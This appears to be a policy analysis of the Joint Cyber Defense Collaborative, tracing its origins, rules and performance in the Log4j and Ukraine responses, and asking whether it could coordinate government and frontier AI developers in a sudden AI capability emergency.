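# The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a model for joint government and AI developer response

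## What the JCDC is and how it was meant to work

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a voluntary body in which US government agencies and private companies plan for cyberattacks and respond to them together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, launched it in August 2021 and runs it. Its members include cloud providers, telephone companies and security firms, and since 2024 CISA has also used it to rehearse AI-related incidents with companies that build AI systems. The JCDC is a standing body, meaning that its members, staff and procedures are in place before an emergency. It is harder to say whether such a body could also bring the government together with frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) in an emergency over AI itself, and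 much of the answer depends on how the JCDC works.

A capability emergency is a sudden rise in what an AI system can do that calls for action by developers and government within days, with or without an attacker. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model and finds that it can break into widely used software faster than the software's makers can repair it. Even before any attack, someone has to decide who may use the model, which software makers to tell first and how much to tell the public. No single party has all the facts needed to decide. The developer knows what the model did in testing, while an intelligence agency may know whether a foreign rival is close to matching it.

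Cyber defense has been split between companies and government for decades, which is why people look to it for a template. King, Gallagher and Inglis (2020), in *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, told a Senate subcommittee that private owners hold roughly 85% of US critical infrastructure, citing the Government Accountability Office. The companies see intrusions first and control the machines, while the government has foreign intelligence and the power to prosecute. Neither can do much alone against a capable state, and both may have only hours to respond.

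### Who does what in US cyber defense

No single agency defends the country's networks. CISA works with the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and water plants. It warns them of threats and helps them prepare for and recover from attacks. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), which Congress asked to devise a national cyber strategy, described CISA as the primary interface between the federal government and those owners.

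The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates intrusions as crimes and as foreign espionage. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps secure the government's most sensitive systems. It also runs a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center for defense contractors. US Cyber Command conducts the military's operations in cyberspace. The commissioners wanted these agencies to work more closely with CISA but accepted that some law enforcement, military and intelligence powers were best kept separate from that work.

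The National Cyber Director, a White House official, sits above the agencies. According to a summary of the governing statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, the director advises the National Security Council, checks agencies' cyber budgets against the national strategy, and leads planning for the federal response to major attacks, including work with private companies. This planning overlaps with the JCDC's job. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had divided the roles so that the director would coordinate strategy and policy from the White House, while CISA would be the central coordinator of the day-to-day work.

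Companies in the same industry, such as banks or electric utilities, often share warnings through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Most industries also have a federal department that knows their business, such as the Department of Energy for the power grid. A utility that finds foreign intruders in its control systems might therefore hear from the FBI about evidence, from CISA about warning others, from the Department of Energy about keeping the power on, and from its ISAC about what other utilities have seen. The JCDC was an attempt to bring these conversations together, preferably before an intrusion.

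### From planning cell to collaborative

The idea for the JCDC came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. In its March 2020 report, the commission complained that joint planning had mostly excluded companies and had reacted to one incident at a time. Agencies had not met to settle who had jurisdiction over what, or to find the gaps. The commission warned that a coordinated defense against the next cyber campaign was "unlikely to be timely or effective."

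It proposed a Joint Cyber Planning Cell inside CISA, with a central planning staff and representatives from every agency that had operational cyber powers. The planners would pick scenarios, work out what each agency and company could contribute, write the plan and exercise it. Agencies would submit their parts for approval through a process set in advance. In a crisis, the National Security Council would approve a course of action that drew on the existing plan, and the Cell would coordinate the agencies carrying it out. The Cell's plans would not cover sanctions, indictments or other ways of punishing an attacker.

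The commissioners most wanted companies to join this planning where the private sector's ability to blunt a threat "rivals or exceeds" the government's. They were thinking of internet providers, cloud companies and software makers. This reasoning applies more strongly to frontier AI developers, because only the developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it alone hosts.

Two other recommendations accompanied the Cell. One was a stronger public-private cyber center within CISA, perhaps with classified and unclassified sides on the British model. The other was a Joint Collaborative Environment, a common platform on which agencies and companies would share and analyze threat data. By August 2020 the Cell had become the Joint Cyber Planning Office, and King and colleagues noted that all these proposals appeared only in the House version of that year's defense authorization act, the annual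 law that sets military policy. The final act for fiscal 2021 included the planning office as section 1715, which became law on 1 January 2021 and is now codified at 6 U.S.C. 665b.

CISA's new director, Jen Easterly, announced the JCDC seven months later, on 5 August 2021, at the Black Hat security conference. In her launch statement, which appears in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2021), she presented it as a planning capability that would let the government get ahead of serious threats instead of reacting to them. CISA (2021) listed nine first company partners:

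- Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which run much of the world's cloud computing
- AT&T, Lumen and Verizon, which carry internet traffic
- CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services and so see intrusions at many customers at once

The JCDC's government partners were the Defense Department, Cyber Command, the NSA, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It first worked on ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data and demands payment to release it) and on a framework for handling incidents at cloud providers.

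Mark Montgomery, a senior adviser to the commission, saw the launch as a chance to combine all three of its ideas: the planning office, the cyber center and the data platform. But he also thought CISA had a lot of organizing left to do and that Congress would have to supply authority and money, Friedman (2021) reported in *CISA’s new ‘collaborative’ group draws praise from Solarium Commission members*. His caution was justified on the data platform, since three years later CSC 2.0 (2024), the commission's successor, was still asking Congress to write the Joint Collaborative Environment into law. CSC 2.0 credited the JCDC with moving the concept forward, but noted that the JCDC's planning and coordination typically involved fewer than 20 participants at a time.

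### What Congress wrote, and what it left out

The founding provision, in the U.S. Code's *Joint cyber planning office* section, creates an office within CISA to develop plans for cyber defense operations for government and private organizations. The plans are to cover protecting against, detecting, responding to and recovering from "cybersecurity risks or incidents," and defending against coordinated malicious operations that could harm critical infrastructure or national interests. CISA's director selects a senior agency official to head the office.

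That official has seven duties. Most concern preparation, including agreeing with other agencies on how to keep plans current, drawing on those agencies' capabilities and legal powers, and running exercises on modeled scenarios. The official must develop plans with companies "to the greatest extent practicable," particularly where companies are better placed than the government to deal with a threat. The official must also help create the agreements that make it possible to carry out the plans quickly once an attack is under way, and support agencies and companies in carrying them out.

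The office's remaining duties relate to offense. Its defense plans should, where appropriate, account for how an adversary might respond to American offensive operations, and it is to help other agencies, as necessary, with offensive and intelligence plans that support cyber defense. Congress went beyond the commissioners' proposal, which had limited their Cell to defensive, non-intelligence campaigns. This could matter to a company that has many customers abroad and thinks of the JCDC as purely protective.

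The law gives companies a weaker role than CISA's account of the JCDC does. By statute, the office consists of the planning staff and representatives of federal departments and agencies. Private firms are listed separately, with state governments and ISACs, among the outsiders the office must "regularly consult." The section does not mention the JCDC by name. CISA built a membership body on top of what Congress had written as a federal planning staff, and it promised companies more than consultation, using the phrase "true co-equal partnership" in its JCDC FAQ.

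The section gives the office no power to make a company join, hand over data, install a fix or withhold a product. The office's head also cannot give orders to the FBI or the NSA; the duties toward other agencies are to coordinate, leverage and support. Congress set no deadline for acting in a crisis and no test for when a crisis has begun. It also left out the commission's National Security Council step, so the section does not settle who decides to put a plan into effect.

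The JCDC's scope also excludes some AI capability emergencies. The U.S. Code defines a cyber defense operation as defensive activity "performed for a cybersecurity purpose." Responding to an AI model that suddenly became very good at finding software flaws would fit that definition, because unpatched flaws are a cybersecurity risk even when nobody is attacking. Responding to a model that could talk a novice through making a pathogen would not fit, even if the problem were urgent.

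### Joining, and what members take on

A company that wants to join emails the JCDC. CISA says it welcomes any critical infrastructure organization, and any other organization with cybersecurity expertise and a useful view of threats. The company's role then depends on what it can offer. One firm might help write a plan for a particular scenario, another might work on a live vulnerability, and a third might only have its analysts exchange observations with CISA's. Some receive a limited partnership that still lets them exchange critical information.

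CISA was slow to make the entry criteria clear. By June 2024, the JCDC had 321 partner organizations. That month, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee asked in *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024) for clear criteria, within 60 days, for taking part in information sharing. The committee wanted current members to know how to stay in and outsiders to know how to join.

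CISA expects every JCDC participant, public or private, to share information in both directions, add to what others have shared, and pass on tips about attackers and their campaigns. It also expects companies to send people with operational jobs, in fields such as threat analysis, vulnerability management or incident response. These expectations put into practice what CISA calls operational collaboration, in which government and companies plan and act together on a threat rather than trade reports about it.

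JCDC participants communicate mostly on Slack, a commercial messaging service. Some channels are permanent, each for a single sector. CISA opens temporary channels for particular problems and can set up smaller ones for sensitive operations. A few channels are mostly unused until an incident, when participants can gather in them immediately. To reach a wider audience, CISA sends one-way broadcasts through the Homeland Security Information Network (a government web portal) and GovDelivery (an email service).

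The JCDC's most useful feature in a capability emergency is perhaps a private channel that already includes the right people. Responders don't have to spend the first hours looking for names and phone numbers.

### Who may see what

Companies will not describe a recent break-in to a group that includes their competitors unless they can control where the information goes. To give them that control, the JCDC relies on dissemination markings such as the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), an international convention among incident responders. The sender marks each message or document with a color that shows how far recipients may share it.

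| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The protocol is separate from government classification, and its color labels carry no legal penalty on their own. It works because members who leak stop receiving sensitive information. CISA requires all JCDC participants to follow strict limits on sharing information, and when a company submits something, CISA works out with that company who can receive it.

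The markings have some legal backing. CISA says it will not release information exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and points in particular to the exemptions for trade secrets, law enforcement records and material that another statute protects. Companies that meet certain conditions can also claim protections under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 when they share cyber threat data.

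These rules suit a list of hostile internet addresses or the details of a software flaw. In a capability emergency, a frontier developer might have to share test results on an unreleased model, which are among its most valuable trade secrets, in a forum that has included Google and Microsoft since its launch. TLP:RED would let the developer choose each recipient, but the recipients would retain what they learned.

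### How a plan comes about

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative* (2022) fact sheet lists the JCDC's three functions as planning, combining information from many sources, and publishing guidance. Planning follows a yearly cycle that starts with CISA choosing which risks to plan for. The 2024 priorities were countering operations by advanced persistent threats (well-resourced attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time), raising the general standard of security, and addressing risks from emerging technology.

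CISA then gathers a working group whose members have expertise relevant to that risk. Most groups have no more than 20 organizations, and many are far smaller, because people speak more freely in small groups. The group decides which defensive steps to include and who will take them. When the plan is activated, CISA, other agencies, companies or some mix of these may carry it out. Each plan has its own activation procedures, which change with circumstances.

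The past efforts listed on CISA's *JCDC Plans & Resources* page have been fairly specific. One covered remote monitoring and management software, which lets IT contractors run their clients' computers from a distance and appeals to intruders for the same reason. Others covered pipelines, open-source software in industrial equipment, and incident response at water utilities. The page also lists an AI tabletop exercise.

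The JCDC's yearly planning cycle is too slow to produce a plan for a sudden emergency. CISA distinguishes deliberate plans, which the group writes ahead of time for a foreseeable scenario, from crisis action plans, which deal with an event already under way. A capability emergency would call for a crisis action plan. Crisis planning goes faster when a deliberate plan already exists for something similar, so what the JCDC could do during the emergency would depend heavily on whether it had chosen AI as a planning topic in an earlier year.

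### From an alert to a published advisory

Suppose a cloud provider sees intruders using an unknown flaw in a popular login product. It sends CISA a report marked TLP:AMBER through a web form and emails its JCDC representative so that the report does not sit in a queue. CISA staff then triage the report, deciding how serious and urgent it is.

CISA then prepares the company's report for others to use. According to its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the agency aggregates the data it has received, validates and analyzes it, anonymizes it, and enriches it before deciding on defensive action. In this example, staff would check whether other reports showed the same intruders, remove whatever identified the cloud provider, and add what other members or agencies knew about the attack. If the case needed more work, CISA could bring the affected companies into a shared channel or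 set up a direct exchange between analysts.

The public eventually sees an advisory that describes the attack, how to detect it and how to fix the flaw. JCDC participants can help write it, and CISA may credit them by name if they agree. ISACs pass it to their members, and the JCDC also has links with more than 100 cyber defense organizations abroad. Private companies that receive the advisory are not required to act on it.

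### The limits CISA set

CISA says in its FAQ that JCDC membership is voluntary and "wholly separate" from federal contracting, so joining neither helps nor hurts a company bidding for government work. This keeps small firms from feeling that they have to join and protects CISA from the suspicion that it sells access. It also means that the government cannot use the JCDC to reward a company for sharing information early or to penalize one that withholds it.

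CISA keeps national policy questions out of the JCDC and usually sends them to the Sector Coordinating Councils, where industries discuss them with the government. This is sensible for ordinary cyber defense, since an analyst tracing an intrusion does not need a debate about regulation in the same channel. In a capability emergency, though, the most urgent question may be whether a developer should hold back a model or cut off some of its users, which is for the company's leadership to decide. CISA asks companies to send threat analysts and incident responders, who can block an attacker's server within minutes but would have to refer a decision about the model to their chief executive.

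## The Log4j response, December 2021

The JCDC was four months old when it faced its first large emergency, a flaw in the free software Log4j. CISA's leaders soon called the response a "proof of concept" for the new body, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA’s Easterly and Goldstein say Log4j response offers ‘proof of concept’*. That claim holds only to the extent that the response ran through the JCDC, and a good deal of it did not. The fullest record is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated the event for the Department of Homeland Security.

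### How a line of text could take over a server

Most programs keep logs of what they have done so that engineers can trace faults and break-ins. Log4j is a library, or ready-made code that programmers add to their own software, that writes logs for Java programs. It dates from 1999. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit.

Log4j can fill in placeholders. If a log message contains a placeholder for the Java version, for example, Log4j swaps in the actual version number. In July 2013 a member of the public proposed a new kind of placeholder and supplied the code for it, which the Log4j team accepted. It used the Java Naming and Directory Interface, or JNDI, a Java feature that can fetch data and even program code from other computers. Log4j looked for placeholders throughout a message, including in any part that a stranger had typed. An attack could then go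 like this:

1. The attacker opens a website's login page and, instead of a username, types a JNDI placeholder with the address of a server that the attacker controls.
2. The login fails, and the website passes the false username to Log4j for the record.
3. Log4j treats the placeholder as an instruction and contacts the attacker's server.
4. The attacker's server sends back code, and the website's server runs it.

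The attacker could now steal data or install ransomware. The method required no password and no click from anyone at the company. Easterly told reporters that as few as 12 characters could be enough, according to Dark Reading's *No Significant Intrusions Related to Log4j Flaw Yet, CISA Says*. The website didn't have to be written in Java, because it might pass the text to another system that was written in Java. Government analysts rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

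Organizations found it harder to locate Log4j than to fix it. Suppose a hospital buys billing software that includes another firm's reporting tool, and that tool uses Log4j. The hospital has never heard of Log4j, and the billing company may not have either. Apache could not warn them because it gives the library away and keeps no list of users. Almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on Log4j by mid-December, and common scanning methods often missed copies inside other products. Some organizations kept a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each program. But when the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing them, none reported having used such a list to find Log4j.

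### Before the public knew

On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. The engineer was following coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling a product's maker privately and allowing time for a repair. Apache considered an embargo impractical because so many organizations used Log4j. Its volunteers wrote the repair in public, as usual, and anyone could see the discussion from 29 November. They had a test version ready on 6 December but issued no security warning with it.

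The engineer wrote again on 9 December. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted on WeChat a partly redacted picture of an attack, and people on Twitter soon reported real attacks. Apache released the fixed version on 10 December, earlier than planned. The Board suspected that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this.

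One technology company had seen someone use the flaw as early as 1 December, probably to try out the engineer's demonstration. The Board otherwise found no sign of attacks before 9 December, even in classified material.

The JCDC played no part during these sixteen days. CISA learned of the flaw when it became public on 10 December, according to The CyberWire's *CISA discusses progress on Log4shell (as other open-source vulnerabilities are reported)* (2022).

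### What the government did

From then on, federal agencies acted almost every day. Most of these actions required either a website or legal authority, neither of which the JCDC provided.

| Date | Action | Authority | Was the JCDC needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | CISA tells everyone to update Log4j and adds the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities | Advice to companies; a standing directive makes civilian federal agencies fix whatever is in the catalog | No |
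| 11 December | CISA announces a JCDC senior leadership group; JCDC companies join a call | None, since members take part voluntarily | Yes |
| 13 December | CISA briefs infrastructure owners by phone and opens a public list of affected products | None; anyone may use the list | Partly, as one source of information |
| 15 December | The FBI asks victims to report attacks | A request | No |
| 17 December | CISA orders civilian federal agencies to act | Emergency power under 44 U.S.C. 3553(h) | No |
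| 22 December | Eight agencies from five countries publish a joint advisory | Advice | No, though it built on guidance prepared with members |
| 4 January | The Federal Trade Commission threatens companies that leave consumers' data exposed | Its own enforcement powers | No |

The call on Saturday, 11 December, is the clearest case of the JCDC working as its founders intended. Jen Miller-Osborn of Palo Alto Networks later told a Senate committee that it let competitors share "raw situational awareness" with the government and one another, according to CyberScoop's *CISA’s new JCDC worked as intended, witnesses say at Senate hearing*. That means companies described what they saw on their customers' networks before checking it or writing it up. CISA could presumably have called the same firms without a JCDC, but it would have had to decide over a weekend whom to invite and on what terms.

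In her statement that day, Easterly said the leadership group, with the FBI and the NSA taking part, would coordinate action and give its members a shared view of the threat (CISA, 2021). CISA also set up a Slack channel for JCDC companies and "other key technology companies" to share threat information, so the JCDC's membership evidently did not include every company CISA wanted involved. Another channel was for the JCDC's government partners.

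Credit for the list of affected products is harder to assign. CISA put the list on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and officials had counted some 2,800 vulnerable products by 10 January. In a statement on 20 December, after a call that nearly 5,000 people had joined, CISA (2021) said it had led the response "through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative" and named the list among the results. CISA gave the Board a fuller account, in which Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, and staff at the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre provided critical input in setting up the list, and many other researchers then submitted products. Federal News Network's *Officials say Log4j response proves out promise of new public-private partnership* made a more modest claim than the press statement, reporting that the information came from the JCDC "and elsewhere."

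CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021), issued on 17 December, gave federal agencies until 5 p.m. on 23 December to identify every system that accepted data from the internet and check its software against the list. They then had to update each affected product, apply an approved stopgap or take the product off the network. By 28 December they had to report what they had done. Federal law obliges agencies to obey such directives, with exceptions for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. CISA could only recommend the same steps to private companies. It closed the directive in April 2022 and moved the remaining work to its standing rules for the catalog.

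The Federal Trade Commission came closest to putting pressure on companies, with a warning in a blog post that it had not coordinated directly with CISA. According to anecdotes that CISA gave the Board, the post led many organizations to fix their systems. This evidence is weak, but it persuaded the Board to recommend that regulators use their own powers to support CISA's guidance.

### What the review board found

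President Biden had ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to study serious cyber incidents, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Log4j was its first case. Members first met on 25 February 2022 and published their report on 11 July. They met with nearly 40 organizations and asked 60 for information, all on a voluntary basis. They admitted not reaching some industries, including medical devices and home networking equipment. In the Board's *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), members said they wanted the structure, authorities and resources that would make the Board last.

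The Board described its findings as independent, but it had close ties to the people it was studying. Easterly had commissioned the review and offered CISA's resources for it. The Board's fifteen members included a CISA official and people from Google, Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks, all JCDC companies. Their positions helped them reconstruct events but may have made it harder for them to ask whether the JCDC had been necessary.

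The Board reported that it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure and that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. But Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw 400 exploitation attempts a second five days after disclosure, and one security company investigated several ransomware cases between January and March 2022. CISA had given reporters a similar account to the Board's on 10 January. The Record's *CISA director* reported that federal agencies had mostly seen cryptomining, in which criminals use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, and other minor incidents. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CISA director*, the only damaging attack officials named was one on the Belgian Defense Ministry.

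SecurityWeek's *CISA Concerned About Risk Posed by Log4Shell to Critical Infrastructure* reported that officials thought quick work by many organizations was the likely reason for the low number of serious attacks. SC Media's *CISA sees low levels of Log4j exploitation against agencies and critical infrastructure* noted that officials also said they could not see enough to assess the damage fully. The Board had the same trouble six months later because nobody kept a central record of Log4j break-ins, many organizations did not track them, and reporting was mostly voluntary. The low count could therefore reflect a good response, uninterested attackers or poor records, and the Board could not determine how much each contributed.

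One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly the work of sixteen people employed full time for a year. Organizations put off other work, including fixing other flaws, and the Cyber Safety Review Board worried that exhausted defenders would leave the profession. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in use for a decade or longer. Chris Inglis, the National Cyber Director, praised the response but said that repeating it would not amount to a strategy. He told an audience in February 2022 that if the country did the same thing again and again, "we would only lose more slowly," Federal News Network reported.

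### The evidence on the JCDC

Kiersten Todt, CISA's chief of staff, called the JCDC a "tremendous vehicle" and said CISA had become the single authoritative source of information. But the Board learned from its interviews that many people first heard of the flaw on Twitter. Defenders were overwhelmed by alerts from companies, researchers, journalists and governments, and they struggled to find guidance they could confidently act on. Interviewees who discussed CISA's own guidance generally liked it, but the Board still recommended that CISA get better at producing authoritative information.

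The Board wrote that the JCDC had helped collect and organize data about the flaw's effects. It added that "a number of stakeholders" considered the JCDC an important catalyst for sharing information. The footnotes to that sentence identify only two: the federal chief information security officer, who was also a member of the Board, and an unnamed executive at a security company. A JCDC member also told the Board that the Slack channels had been useful in both directions, especially early on.

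The best evidence of the JCDC's value is that its member companies gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. They also supplied some material that never became public, which CISA used to improve its guidance. The figure comes from Eric Goldstein, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, so it is the agency's account of its own program, but it is specific. A few days mattered a lot, since one technology company saw scanning for the flaw jump within two hours after the flaw was made public.

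The Board found that the organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act. It did not estimate how many systems were fixed sooner because of the JCDC, or compare JCDC members with other organizations.

The benefits to smaller organizations are particularly uncertain. FCW's *CISA's public-private cyber defense group helped speed Log4j mitigation, experts say* (2022) reported that the JCDC had helped underfunded organizations as well as major businesses. But it quoted Miller-Osborn on what the JCDC could do for smaller firms, and CyberScoop interpreted her remarks as being about the future.

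### How much would have happened anyway

Security companies had begun to act before the Saturday call. Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, published advice on detecting attacks on 9 December. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, followed on the 10th, and Microsoft and Google on the 11th. Most of these companies belonged to the JCDC, but they didn't need it to alert them to the danger to their customers.

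Volunteers did much of the remaining work. The joint advisory of 22 December, CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities* (2021), directed readers to scanning tools and detection rules that individual researchers and private firms had posted online. The agencies warned that they had not yet validated this material. Sharing these resources was useful but did not require a formal partnership.

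Cisco's experience is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Brad Arkin, its chief security officer, told the Senate committee on 8 February that Cisco had identified its affected products and had patches available within 10 days. After Heartbleed, a similarly widespread flaw in 2014, identifying the products alone had taken 50 days. Arkin said the "key differentiator" was that Cisco could now see which software it used, according to *Collaboration Key to Log4j Response*, published by Duo, a security company that Cisco owns. FCW quoted him more briefly and put the 10-day figure next to his praise for the JCDC, so a reader could easily conclude that the JCDC explained the faster response.

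He did credit the JCDC with the narrower benefit of telling Cisco which techniques attackers were actually using, which helped the company decide what to fix first. He also asked the government to keep such information at the lowest possible classification, because he could not use a secret briefing he couldn't share with the rest of his company. A frontier developer would have the same problem if an intelligence agency warned only its cleared executives about a threat to its model.

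Other governments managed without the JCDC. Israel's cyber agency combined its own scans with data from internet providers to find vulnerable systems, and it told the Board it had fixed the vulnerability relatively quickly. Britain's agency used a scoring system it had introduced after an earlier scare over Microsoft's email software. These comparisons are loose, since both countries are smaller than the United States and their agencies have different powers, but they suggest that a government can respond well to a flaw like this through several kinds of arrangement.

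The record doesn't support a numerical estimate of the JCDC's effect, so this is a rough guess. Without the JCDC, most patches would probably have come out at about the same time, but CISA would have known less about the attacks in the first week, and its advice would have been somewhat later or worse.

### Why cooperation came easily

The flaw was already public when the JCDC companies joined their call, so they could talk without worrying that a leak would help attackers, and nobody had to decide whom to tell. That decision was harder in the two weeks before, when Apache and Alibaba knew about the flaw and CISA did not. China has tried to settle the question by law, with rules that require companies to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days. Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache, and news outlets reported that the ministry then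 suspended a partnership with it. The Board could not verify the reason for the suspension, but it feared that such rules would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before anyone repaired them. A capability emergency could easily begin in private too, and so may the AI-discovered flaws that Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse opened in July 2026, was set up to handle.

Apache also released a first patch on 10 December, so CISA could simply advise people to find Log4j and update it. Apache had to issue more updates through 28 December to fix further flaws. The repeated updates confused and tired people, and many companies had to wait for their suppliers. Still, everyone was working toward the same fix. If a developer discovered a dangerous new ability in a model, the participants might first have to argue about whether any fix existed.

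The Log4j flaw affected the JCDC companies as users of the software. Volunteers had written Log4j as free software, and no JCDC member had made it or profited from selling it. A company that admitted using it was disclosing something its rivals had probably done too. In an AI emergency, one member might have built the source of the danger, and its competitors on the call would stand to gain from its trouble.

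Finally, no firm had to stop selling anything. Companies could update their products instead, though the response took an enormous amount of labor and some organizations switched systems off until they could repair them. The firmest demand, that agencies remove software they could not make safe, applied only to the federal government's own systems, where CISA had legal authority. The JCDC never had to ask a member to give up revenue for everyone else's safety, whereas a developer told to withhold its newest model would give up a lot of revenue.

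## Growth and members' complaints, 2022 to 2024

Log4j caught CISA by surprise, but the JCDC had some time to prepare for its next emergency. In early 2022, as Russia moved toward invading Ukraine, CISA worried that Russian cyberattacks would reach American companies, and the JCDC wrote a plan for such attacks. It won praise for its work during the invasion. Over the next two years it grew to more than 300 organizations, while some skilled contributors stopped taking part.

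### The Ukraine plan

The Russia-Ukraine Tensions Plan is a useful test of whether anyone uses the JCDC's plans. According to CISA's *Connecting the Dots to Drive Down Cyber Risk Together* (2022), the JCDC wrote the plan and then tested it in February, the month of the invasion, in a tabletop exercise, where participants talk through an imagined attack. The plan was meant to help members assess hostile cyber activity linked to the invasion, in or beyond the region, and prepare their responses.

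CISA's main evidence of the JCDC's benefits is Shields Up, a public campaign that urged American organizations to prepare for Russian attacks. JCDC members helped set it up and supplied a significant part of its technical guidance. Goldstein (2022) told a House panel that the material included advice for chief executives and instructions for protecting satellite links and backup power supplies. Much of this was probably useful, but CISA could have run an advice campaign without a joint plan.

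CrowdStrike described more ambitious work. Meyers (2022), the company's head of intelligence, testified in April that it had worked through the JCDC for several weeks with "select industry partners." UPI (2022) reported that together they disrupted infrastructure Russia had prepared for cyber operations, which was full operational collaboration. But Meyers was describing a few chosen firms, and it is unclear whether they were following the Tensions Plan.

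CISA's staff gave a mixed account of how much planning the JCDC did that year. In December, Friedman (2022) reported in *CISA moves into Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative planning phase* that the JCDC was only starting its "defense planning." Alaina Clark, who led CISA's outreach to outside organizations, said CISA had paused this work to deal with immediate threats, including Russia. She may have meant the yearly cycle of deliberate plans, in which case the Tensions Plan was closer to a crisis action plan. Either way, emergencies had displaced the preparation that Congress created the office to do.

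People who briefed CISA's advisory committee two years later still named Ukraine as a model to build on. They praised the practical discussions and the near-real-time flow of intelligence in both directions. There is therefore fairly good evidence that members had useful discussions, but only weak evidence that they carried out a written plan.

### More members and a longer list of tasks

In April 2022 CISA extended the JCDC to companies that build or protect industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and assembly lines. Security Magazine's *CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to include industrial control systems leaders* (2022) named nine of them, including Siemens, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and the security firm Dragos. These companies knew things that the original members didn't, since a cloud provider sees little of what happens inside a water plant.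 CISA wanted them to help plan how to defend control systems, advise on government guidance and share what they saw during live incidents.

The JCDC's launch announcement named nine companies. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee counted 321 partner organizations on 6 May 2024. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of the JCDC, put the number at more than 340 around its third anniversary that August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA’s Clayton Romans Touts Accomplishments of JCDC*. The later counts include partner organizations of every kind, so they are not quite comparable with the first, but the growth was clearly large.

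The May membership included organizations from 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors listed in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Dams, nuclear power, emergency services and government facilities had no direct representative. The advisory committee pointed out that JCDC companies had customers in every sector, so CISA still had some view of those four through their suppliers.

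CISA also expanded the JCDC's work with a 2023 agenda that covered collective response to incidents, risks concentrated in a few widely used products or suppliers, and communities at high risk of attack. The task most relevant to a capability emergency was updating the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, the federal guide to who does what in a major cyber incident. CISA had not changed the plan since 2016. Seth McKinnis, the JCDC's chief of future plans, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Cybersecurity Collaborative Targets Open-Source Software* that the plan covered federal duties at length but had little on private industry.

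The JCDC had meant to do this in 2023, but its 2024 priorities still included finishing and publishing the guide. The other priorities were helping election officials, reducing the damage from ransomware, persuading software makers to build safer products, and lowering the risk that AI posed to infrastructure. During the first phase of the Ukraine war, Easterly had asked Congress for $71 million for the JCDC, according to HSToday's *CISA Director Warns of Threat of ‘Cascading Attacks’ from Russia Like NotPetya*. Even with that money, the list was long for an office that had already postponed its planning once.

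Romans could point out that members had contributed to most of the advisories, guides and fact sheets that CISA issued in those three years, and that the JCDC had carried out plans for pipelines and for remote monitoring software. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* named Mandiant, GreyNoise and IBM's X-Force among the firms that had contributed since July 2023. Such lists show activity, but not how many attacks failed because of it.

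### Contributors who stepped back

In early February 2024 POLITICO published the most damaging account of the JCDC, John Sakellariadis's *Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away*. Five outside security professionals told him that they and many colleagues had stopped contributing or cut back sharply. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, an analyst at the security company SentinelOne, said the JCDC had "been dead for a while now."

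Some members complained that CISA did not pass on information in time. A senior threat analyst at a security firm said the firm had once warned CISA of an imminent ransomware attack, and CISA took months to pass the warning on. By then the attackers had struck the victim, a US company. The analyst would not name the victim or give dates, so POLITICO could not confirm the story. The firm now bypasses CISA when it has information about ransomware.

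Everyone Sakellariadis interviewed said that CISA staffed the JCDC mostly with lawyers and policy specialists. A former CISA official put the number of technical specialists at about a dozen out of roughly 200. If that figure is right, it could explain the delays, because someone must judge whether a tip on Slack is real before sending it to a possible victim. Goldstein replied that experts from elsewhere in CISA regularly helped, and that partnerships often had to begin with a company's senior people.

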